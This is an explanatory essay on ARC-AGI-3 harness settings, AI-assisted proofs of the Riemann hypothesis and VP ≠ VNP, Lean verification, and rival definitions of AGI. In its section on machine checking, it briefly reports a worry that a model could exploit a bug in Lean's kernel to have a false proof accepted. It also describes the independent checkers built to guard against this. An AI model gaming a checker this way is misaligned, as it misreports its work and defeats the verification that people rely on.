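In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness was responsible for much of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. The harness showed the model its past moves and the brief notes it had written with them, but deleted its private reasoning after every action. The model therefore had to work out the game again on each turn, without the plans behind its earlier moves. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, that is room for about 42 grids of 4,096 cells, and some levels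 take more than 42 moves.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a conversation that has grown too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens as before.

ARC Prize had chosen a bare harness because it wanted to measure the model rather than the skill of the people who prepare it for a test. In one of its trials, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The harness's designers had worked with only three of the public games, and their strategies evidently suited some of the others by luck. This is a good argument against harnesses built for the benchmark, but a weaker one against OpenAI's two settings, which contain nothing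 about the games. Those settings also bring the model's conditions closer to those of the human testers, who could remember their thoughts from one move to the next.

The Duke trial bears on another disagreement, about what makes the games hard. ARC Prize concluded from the trial that models can read the grids well enough, since Opus needed only the right strategy. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception limits the models' performance more than planning does. The trial can't settle this, because the Duke harness let Opus run Python code on its record of the game, and Opus may have used the code for some of the perception.

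ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the Standard harness, depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, even when the no-reasoning setting was included. Astra's lower scores with the Standard harness were therefore mostly due to losing its earlier reasoning.

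The harness doesn't explain all of the progress, though. Under ARC Prize's own conditions, the best OpenAI score rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September.

ARC Prize now reports both figures because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares every company's models through the same interface, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with this harness. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory tools its own developer designed. The results page gives 99.95% for GPT-6, so the November scores in the table probably come from the Provider Adapter as well.

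### Astra's notes and moves

Astra wrote its notes in a shorthand that it made up for each game. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a plan for changing the lengths of two mechanisms, which Astra had named by their colour numbers. In a different game, it wrote "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to record that the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

These notes describe how the parts of the new game behave, unlike GPT-5.5's comparisons with Breakout. They probably also influenced Astra's play, because they were the only part of its reasoning that the Standard harness kept. Researchers could test this by altering a note and checking whether the next move changes to match, as they have done with chains of thought.

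With the Provider Adapter and the most reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that even a model that solved the games would have to explore more than people do. Instead, models tended either to fail or, once they had grasped how a game worked, to play about as efficiently as people.

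Astra cost much more than a person. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set. ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

ARC Prize said at the launch that a full score wouldn't prove that a system was AGI, and it kept to this after Astra's result. Unlike much of the world, the games have a fixed format, the same action in the same state always has the same effect, and each level has a definite end. Even though the games are private, a developer can train a model on thousands of similar ones, so Astra may have had more relevant practice than the people tested.

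### Unsolved problems

GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines, when it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Being good at research mathematics evidently didn't make it good at small puzzle games, at least with the harness used in that test.

Many more mathematical results came that autumn. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, and Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error. *This is normal bad work* (Huiberts, 2026), a guest post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog, counts 372 results in the remaining 719 manuscripts. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* puts the number of problems the model attempted at about 4,000. The model therefore made progress on about one in eleven, usually after a single prompt.

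In November models solved much more famous problems, beginning with the Riemann hypothesis. A few days later they proved VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, the permanent adds every product that takes one number from each row and never uses a column twice, while the determinant subtracts some of them. In *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, Gil (2026) uses the table with rows 1, 2, 3; 4, 5, 6; and 7, 8, 9, which has determinant 0 and permanent 450.

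A table with 30 rows has about 2.7 × 10³² such products. Finding the determinant doesn't require calculating them all, because the minus signs allow shortcuts that take tens of thousands of steps. Valiant conjectured that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent using only addition and multiplication. In more than forty years, nobody had proved that the permanent of a table with m rows needs more than about m² × log m steps, according to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). The new proofs show that the number of steps needed eventually exceeds every fixed power of m as m grows.

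An internal version of Claude found one proof that VP ≠ VNP, wrote the 70-page paper and translated the argument into about 73,000 lines of Lean. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff helped improve the presentation. OpenAI published its own proof less than four hours later. The two proofs share some ideas but differ in important steps, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026).

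The result doesn't settle the better-known question of whether P equals NP, because ordinary computers can manipulate the individual bits of a number and so might have shortcuts that addition and multiplication don't offer.

### What machine checking establishes

A proof in Lean is a program that spells out every logical step. A small piece of software called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if one doesn't follow. This check doesn't depend on whether the argument looks convincing, so passing it is much better evidence that a proof is correct than approval from another language model or from a referee too tired to check every step.

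Lean can't check whether the formal theorem is the one people care about. If someone had defined the zeta function wrongly, Lean could accept a valid proof of an irrelevant statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers dealt with this and other risks within a day of the proof's release. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had examined it carefully. Dozens of people compiled the code successfully. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

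They used several checkers because the kernel might have a fault. AI models had become good at finding such faults in 2026, and some people worried that a model might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) wrote that he hadn't seen a model do this unless someone asked it to, but he had built a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. His checker was among those that accepted the Riemann proof. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) observed on the day of the announcement that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction so far, while several without one had.

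Lean checks a proof's code, not any explanation published with it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids. They showed that the Lean proof and the written proof were different arguments, so checking the first didn't verify the second.

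The certificates rule out recall as an alternative to reasoning, because a model can't have recalled a proof that nobody had written. For months, some mathematicians had been reading the one rival manuscript on the Riemann hypothesis, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo. But it takes a different approach, and readers reported errors in it within hours of its publication.

### How Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis

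The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the number of primes can differ from its expected value. For example, a standard estimate gives about 78,628 primes up to one million, and there are 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number we count up to, and the square root of one million is 1,000. Bernhard Riemann stated it as a claim about where the zeta function equals zero.

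Mathematicians had long known how to prove a counterpart of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. One such proof, by Sergei Stepanov, limits the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial that has each solution as a root many times over. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting repetitions, so if every solution is a root 50 times over, the equation has at most 20 solutions. Checking for repeated roots involves differentiating the polynomial, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

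*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's statement describing how he and Claude got around this. They first found some new and fairly simple ideas in a toy version of the problem. Alpöge then guided the work to a similar situation among automorphic forms, highly symmetric functions central to modern number theory. There they tried chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one automorphic form into another, with each lift playing the role of a repeated root. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge expected this one detail to astonish other mathematicians, and he wrote that Claude surprised him in this way dozens of times.

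He had been working with Claude for months, and they built on other recent results by AI. His timeline begins on 6 October with an OpenAI result on Stepanov's method and ends on 16 November with the proof. Before that proof, AI had shown that the relevant zeros are at most 3/8 from the line where Riemann conjectured they lie.

Marcus (2026) concludes in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI couldn't have found the proof alone, and that an AGI wouldn't have needed a mathematician to guide it. Alpöge's account supports the first point for the early stages, since he chose the toy problem's counterpart and set the direction. He also describes Claude as far ahead of him near the end. He works for Anthropic, which sells Claude, but he gives specific examples that other mathematicians can check against the code. VP ≠ VNP needed much less human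 help, so not every major result requires as much guidance as Alpöge gave.

### Whether the proofs only recombine known techniques

Aaronson's title is a joke about the phrase "stochastic parrots". The thesis behind that phrase has a more serious successor, which is that models have learned thousands of techniques from published mathematics and only combine them in new orders.

Some of the evidence fits. In September Tao (2026) praised a result on fluid equations that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had obtained with AI, and said it pushed two other mathematicians' approach further than they had. In November Tao wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that their new Navier–Stokes proof followed one of the expected paths. The Riemann proof seemed to him, on a first look, to use the full power of the Langlands program,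 a large project that connects distant parts of number theory. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist whom Torres cites, likewise said it drew on most of the number theory of the past fifty years.

But mathematicians had set a standard before they knew the answer. In March, Tao said that proving the Riemann hypothesis would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). More recently, he had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. By his standard, a recombination can be a major discovery if nobody had made the connection before. Replacing Stepanov's repeated roots with a chain of theta lifts looks like such a connection. It will be unclear whether the proof also contains a new type of mathematics until people have worked through it. Two days after the announcement,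 Marcus pointed out that nobody had yet drawn any general lessons from the proof.

According to 张, the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur said that the VP ≠ VNP proofs went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had previously mastered.

Anyone who raises this objection also has to specify what would count as more than recombination. Human proofs use known techniques too, so the broadest version of the objection would imply that most mathematicians don't reason. A narrower version is that models succeed only on problems close to ones that people have already solved. If that were true, models would fail on problems that experts had attacked for decades with every technique they knew, but models have solved some of them.

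Combining known techniques at random wouldn't have worked either. If a proof needs 20 steps in the right order and each could use any of 1,000 techniques, there are 10⁶⁰ sequences to try. The model must have some way to pick out the few promising ones. A finished proof doesn't show whether it does this with abstract representations, like those that researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, or with a very large number of learned associations. Tracing the computation might, but Anthropic's method is too slow for texts this long.

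Given how many problems the model didn't solve in the October results, one might still suspect that AI companies report the problems that happen to suit their models. The Riemann hypothesis is a better test because people had named it in advance, as Bubeck did in 2023. Few expected a proof so soon. A week before the announcement, users of the site Metaculus forecast one for about 2035. In August, after Claude had proved a related result, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution.

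### Success where nothing checks the answer

A program can check whether the model has succeeded in both kinds of test, because the game moves on to the next level or Lean accepts the proof. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argued in March that reasoning models could automate a field only if they already had extensive knowledge of it and the field gave exact feedback on correct answers. Astra's results weaken the case for the first condition, since Astra had no specific knowledge of the private games, but not for the second, since the games give exact feedback.

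Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything with a definite test, including AI research. Williams considers the possibility that these methods won't work far beyond mathematics and code. In that case, a model could solve the hardest problems in number theory and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Mathematics provides some evidence on this, because part of the work can't be checked automatically. Sophie Huiberts argues that anyone who proves a theorem also has to explain which steps are new, credit earlier ideas and write so that others can build on the result. She finds that the October manuscripts fail to do this, because attributions are missing and the results are split into small pieces across hundreds of documents. The Riemann proof came with no readable paper. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians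 Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages, after Alpöge admitted that his earlier figure of 250,000 was a joke.

The models were much better at finding proofs than at explaining them, but this may not be a fixed limit. Claude's proof of VP ≠ VNP came with a paper of ordinary length, and developers may have put less effort into training models to write clearly than to be right.

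AI's ability to choose problems is even harder to check. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many say it has solved chess and Go. The rules of chess fix what counts as winning, but mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking. People chose almost all the problems AI solved in 2026. The August result was a partial exception. Anthropic had asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude came back with a different theorem about the zeta function, offered to write it up, and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

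## Definitions of artificial general intelligence

Whether a model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis counts as AGI depends on how the term is defined. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI was here. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker NVIDIA, said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted.

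The term "artificial general intelligence" has two independent origins. The physicist Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper, which hardly anyone noticed, for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can do almost any part of an operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. In 2001 Ben Goertzel and other researchers wanted a book title that would distinguish their subject from chess programs and spam filters. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), they rejected "Real AI" and "Synthetic Intelligence" before Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". They learned of Gubrud's paper in about 2005, when he said in an online discussion that he had used the term first.

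Goertzel's 2007 book describes an AGI as a system that has "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", solves complex problems in a variety of contexts, and learns to solve problems that it didn't know about when it was created (quoted in Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*). Gubrud's definition was mostly about what a system can be used for, while the book's was also about how it learns and controls itself. Neither definition included a way to measure these things.

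### Reward in every possible environment

Legg and his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, published a mathematical definition in 2007. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

- π is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses each action from what it has seen and done so far.
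- Υ(π), written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's intelligence.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, with rewards scaled so that the total in any environment is at most 1.
- μ is one of these environments, such as a game of noughts and crosses.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.

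The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments much more weight than complex ones. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, while one that takes 20 bits has a weight of 1/1,048,576. A reward of 0.9 in the first environment therefore adds about 920 times as much to an agent's score as a perfect 1 in the second.

This weighting suits an agent with no prior knowledge of its world, because simple explanations are a sensible place to start, but it works badly for comparing useful systems. A hospital or a chemistry laboratory would take an enormous number of bits to describe, so an agent that failed in both would lose almost none of its score. The formula also ignores how much computing the agent needs, and nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find K for every environment.

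The formula includes all tasks rather than a selection, but K depends on the programming language in which the shortest program is written. Jan Leike and Hutter later showed that a contrived choice of language can give even a simple agent nearly the highest possible score.

### Efficiency in learning new skills

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is the wrong thing to measure. A developer can give a system almost any skill by programming in the answers or supplying unlimited practice. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, couldn't have learned draughts. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, over some range of tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes

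(value of the skill × difficulty of generalising to it) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose two systems reach the same skill level in a new card game. Both start with 10 units of relevant knowledge, but one needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 990. The denominator of each score is the sum of knowledge and experience, which is 20 for the first system and 1,000 for the second, so the first scores fifty times as high. On this view, an AGI would learn as efficiently as people do across the range of things people can learn.

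ARC-AGI-3 applies this idea by counting actions. ARC Prize argues that a score for completion alone would have shown that Astra finished a game, but not how efficiently it learned to. However, the count starts only when the game begins, so it leaves out whatever Astra learned from similar games in training, which belongs in the denominator of Chollet's formula. Companies rarely publish enough about their training data for outsiders to calculate that amount.

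Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, makes a related objection to present models. He told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason better.

Under Chollet's definition, a model that could do any existing job well on its first day would get a very low score if it could do so only because it had trained on a billion hours of recorded work. This result is odd because an employer might never notice anything missing, but the low score would matter when a new kind of job appeared.

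### Economically valuable work

OpenAI has defined AGI in its charter since 2018 as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system can meet this definition regardless of how it achieves its results. The definition is close to the employment test that the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005, which measures the share of human jobs a machine could do.

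The word "most" could refer to occupations, hours worked or wages paid, and a system can meet the definition by one measure but not another. Suppose an economy has ten occupations, and four of them account for 70% of the hours worked. A system that outperformed people in only the other six would qualify by number of occupations but not by hours. The definition also leaves out unpaid work, such as raising one's own children. If enough paid work is physical, a system with no body may be unable to meet the definition.

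Which work is valuable also changes as machines take it over. Once software does a task for almost nothing, people stop paying much for it, and only the work that software can't do remains valuable. A system might therefore qualify when judged against today's jobs but not against the jobs that exist ten years after its release.

OpenAI has also described AGI, in *Our vision for the future of AGI* on its website, as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". A system could meet that description and still do no paid work, for instance because it was too slow or too expensive.

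### The Microsoft contract

The choice of definition once had large financial consequences. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces a clause in OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. In 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, but the definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague to determine when the pre-AGI period ended.

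In December 2024 The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. This financial test is easier to check than the charter's definition, but it doesn't measure generality. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that the iPhone has generated enormous profits without being generally intelligent. A system with every human ability could also fail the test if competitors sold equally good systems cheaply.

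Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could decide when AGI had arrived, and that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare it too early. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would also keep access to OpenAI's models through 2032, including any that came after AGI, so it would lose much less if AGI were declared. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would still end when the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 if that came first.

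The companies changed the terms again in April 2026. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the clause no longer applies, though the announcement (OpenAI, 2026) doesn't mention AGI. Brockman supported this reading in September. According to Huxiu, when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a mission-level or spiritual concept.

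An announcement by OpenAI that AGI has arrived would no longer trigger anything in the contract. There is therefore one less reason to distrust such an announcement, but no panel would have to check it anymore.

### DeepMind's levels

A definition with a single threshold allows only a yes-or-no answer, although systems improve by degrees. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates systems separately on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. It defines a narrow system as one that does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and a general system as one that does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

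| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | No AI involved | Calculator | Work that people do through an online platform |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the median of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
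| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

"Emerging AGI", the general system at level 1, is the closest thing to a formal definition of early AGI. By this definition, a kind of AGI has existed since at least 2023. Marcus asked why a calculator wouldn't count. Under this definition, it doesn't count because it is a narrow system, however good its arithmetic is.

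Morris and colleagues thought that "Competent AGI" came closest to earlier uses of the term, and that no public system, including ChatGPT, had reached it. Language models in 2023 wrote short essays and simple code at the competent level, but on most tasks they were still at the emerging level.

The levels poorly describe systems with uneven abilities. A model that could prove major theorems but did most other tasks no better than an unskilled person would be rated "Emerging", the same level as ChatGPT in 2023. Morris and colleagues also did not specify the set of tasks, so two testers could agree on all of a model's results but assign it different levels.

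### The ten-part score

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They tried to set the list of abilities in advance, and took it from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of data on which test scores rise and fall together in people. The list has ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the score, and an AI that scores 100% counts as AGI.

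| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Find the probability of a dice roll | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
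| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly pick the larger of two numbers | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 did best on abilities that a model can learn from large amounts of text. It scored zero for long-term storage because it couldn't retain what it learned between conversations. Bubeck had noted the same weakness in GPT-4. In reasoning, GPT-5 lost two of the four points for induction and the only point for adaptation, the ability to infer an unstated rule from feedback on whether each answer is right.

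No later model seems to have an official score. In August 2026 the project's website still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models would probably gain most of the missing reasoning points, because the ARC tests measure similar abilities, but results on games don't show how well a model would judge music or remember a film from the week before. Adam Khoja, one of the paper's authors, estimated in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) a 50% chance of a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

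The score is capped at the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics in 2025, so a model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher in that subject. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this cap because they wanted to measure breadth and didn't want brilliance in one subject to hide weaknesses elsewhere. They also left out physical skills and economic value.

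The equal weights are harder to defend. Speed counts as much as reasoning, although most people would care more about reasoning when hiring someone. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that the total can mislead, and recommend publishing the ten scores with it.

### Whether one ability can replace another

An imaginary model that scores 90% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth illustrates the warning about totals. Its arithmetic mean, the kind of average that the ten-part score uses, is (9 × 90 + 0) / 10 = 81%. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is 0 because one of the scores is 0.

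Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats both as cases of a single formula for n scores s₁ to sₙ:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and when p is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more. As p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score. In the table, nine abilities stay at 90% and only the tenth changes.

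| Tenth ability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 82% | 72% | 50% | 10% |
| 50% | 86% | 85% | 83% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

With the arithmetic mean, ten points gained in any ability make up for ten points lost in any other, which assumes that skill in mathematics can replace memory at a fixed rate. With the geometric mean, doubling one score makes up for halving another, but a zero in any ability makes the overall score zero. Taking the lowest score assumes that abilities can't replace each other at all, so improving the other nine doesn't raise the overall score.

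The geometric mean also exaggerates the difference between a score of zero and a very low score. In the table, it rises by 72 points when the tenth ability goes from 0% to 10%, but by only 18 points when that ability goes from 10% to 90%. Fourati avoids zeros by replacing them with one millionth of a full score, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Fourati's figures put its arithmetic mean at 58%, one point higher than the published total. Using one thousandth instead would have given a geometric mean of about 31%, although nobody could distinguish a millionth of an ability from a thousandth. If GPT-5's memory storage rose from 0% to 30%, its arithmetic mean would rise by three points and its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%.

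Fourati's own measure, which averages the results for every p from −1 to 1, gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. Fourati argues that these lower figures are more realistic because they are closer to the models' results on hard reasoning tests, such as GPT-5 Pro's 18% on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles and a percentage of human ability aren't on the same scale. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on the same puzzles, but that doesn't mean it has 95.8% of general intelligence.

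A better reason for a strict average is that a weakness in one ability limits others. Reasoning depends on working memory, and learning a job depends on remembering what happened the day before. Fourati also cites the finding that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others, but this correlation in people doesn't show whether one ability can substitute for another in a machine.

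Human cases suggest that neither extreme is right. A blind scholar would get at most a few points for visual processing, and a geometric mean could reduce her total to almost nothing, though she is clearly a general intelligence. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form new memories of events, but he still scored above average on an intelligence test. He needed care from others for the rest of his life, which no one would expect from a total of 90%.

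How well one ability can replace another also depends on the available tools. Developers compensate for models' poor long-term memory with long context windows, and for their unreliable recall with internet search. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they give a false impression of generality and will fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. The workarounds can be effective on shorter tasks. Astra solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that preserved and summarised its earlier reasoning.

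### A profile with no total

Burnell and colleagues, a Google DeepMind group that includes Legg and Morris, propose a framework that does not average abilities. It has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine these.

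Testers would give a system and a large sample of people the same private tasks under the same conditions, then report the percentage of people the system outperforms in each of the ten faculties. A system below the median in any faculty would have a significant weakness. Even if a system reached the 99th percentile in every faculty, Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no sample includes the full range of human ability.

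This plan for measurement has not yet produced results. The published profiles describe hypothetical systems, and good tests of learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition don't yet exist.

Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose what a system contains and users never use the model on its own. This makes the result more useful but harder to interpret. For example, if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches. They would therefore give people taking the test the same tools.

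The framework is meant to measure what a system accomplishes, regardless of how. Yet under its definition, automatic pattern matching typically wouldn't count as reasoning, and a test that scores only answers can't always rule out pattern matching.

### Choosing the human standard

Nearly all of these definitions compare machines with people, but they differ on which people. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. Morris and colleagues use adults who have the skill in question, so they would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are fluent and literate in English.

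The two standards differ greatly for specialised work. Most adults can't translate a contract from Finnish into Korean, so a system that produced a rough, partly wrong translation would beat the average person but might still be worse than every professional translator. For tasks that nearly everyone practises, such as following a conversation, the standards are almost the same.

Probably only a small minority of people are above the median in all ten faculties. The proportion would be 1 in 1,024 if the faculties were unrelated, and it is higher than that because abilities tend to go together. A machine that reached the median in every faculty would therefore be more consistently capable than most of the people it was compared with.

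Requiring expert performance in every field is stricter still, because no person is an expert in law, surgery and plumbing. The strictest standard is to match the best human performance at everything. Hendrycks and colleagues reject the combined knowledge of all educated people as their standard, calling it superhuman. But a full score under their own definition still requires mastery in all ten areas, which many people with degrees would not show.

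People sometimes combine these standards without saying so. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten tasks and would accept success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. The list includes ordinary tasks, such as understanding a new film, and tasks that almost no one can do, such as making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

Musser attributes part of the confusion to people now using "AGI" to mean superintelligence, which far exceeds human ability, or even to mean consciousness. Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". That level is useful because it indicates when machines could take over what people do, but nothing about the nature of intelligence makes it special.

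The comparison must also specify a single AI system. An unreleased OpenAI model produced the company's Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra was used only to check it formally, so AGI Society argues that the proof isn't evidence about Astra's own abilities. Crediting one system with the achievements of several is the same mistake as comparing it with a composite of all human experts, except that it favours the machine.

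### Generality relative to a set of tasks

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that matching human performance doesn't establish that a system is general in any absolute sense, whichever people it is compared with. Human abilities are themselves adapted to a limited range of tasks. People are very bad at multiplying thousands of large numbers, for example.

Majumdar writes a claim of AGI as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B). A is the system and T is the set of tasks. μ specifies how often each task comes up, Π measures performance, and B limits resources such as time, memory and computing. Without the last four, the claim is undefined. The average performance is

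G(A) = E[Π(τ, A; B)], where τ is a task drawn at random according to μ

Whether a model counts as general can depend on the mix of tasks used to test it. If a model succeeds at 95% of short written tasks and 20% of month-long projects, its average is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 20 = 87.5% when 90% of the tasks are short, and 57.5% when half are. With a threshold of 80%, the model would count as general on the first set of tasks but not on the second.

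Majumdar also concludes that an arbitrarily small change in the tasks can make a system lose its AGI status. This depends on what "small" means. Replacing 1% of the tasks with ones the system always fails lowers its average score by at most one percentage point, so only a system just above the threshold would lose the status. A slight change to every task can lower the score much more. When Apple's researchers added an irrelevant detail about small kiwis to an arithmetic problem, earlier models got it wrong.

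No program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI. This rules out a universal test, including one that a system runs on itself, but it doesn't prevent ordinary testing. If a model succeeds at 900 of 1,000 tasks drawn at random from an agreed set, its true success rate on that set is very likely within two percentage points of 90%.

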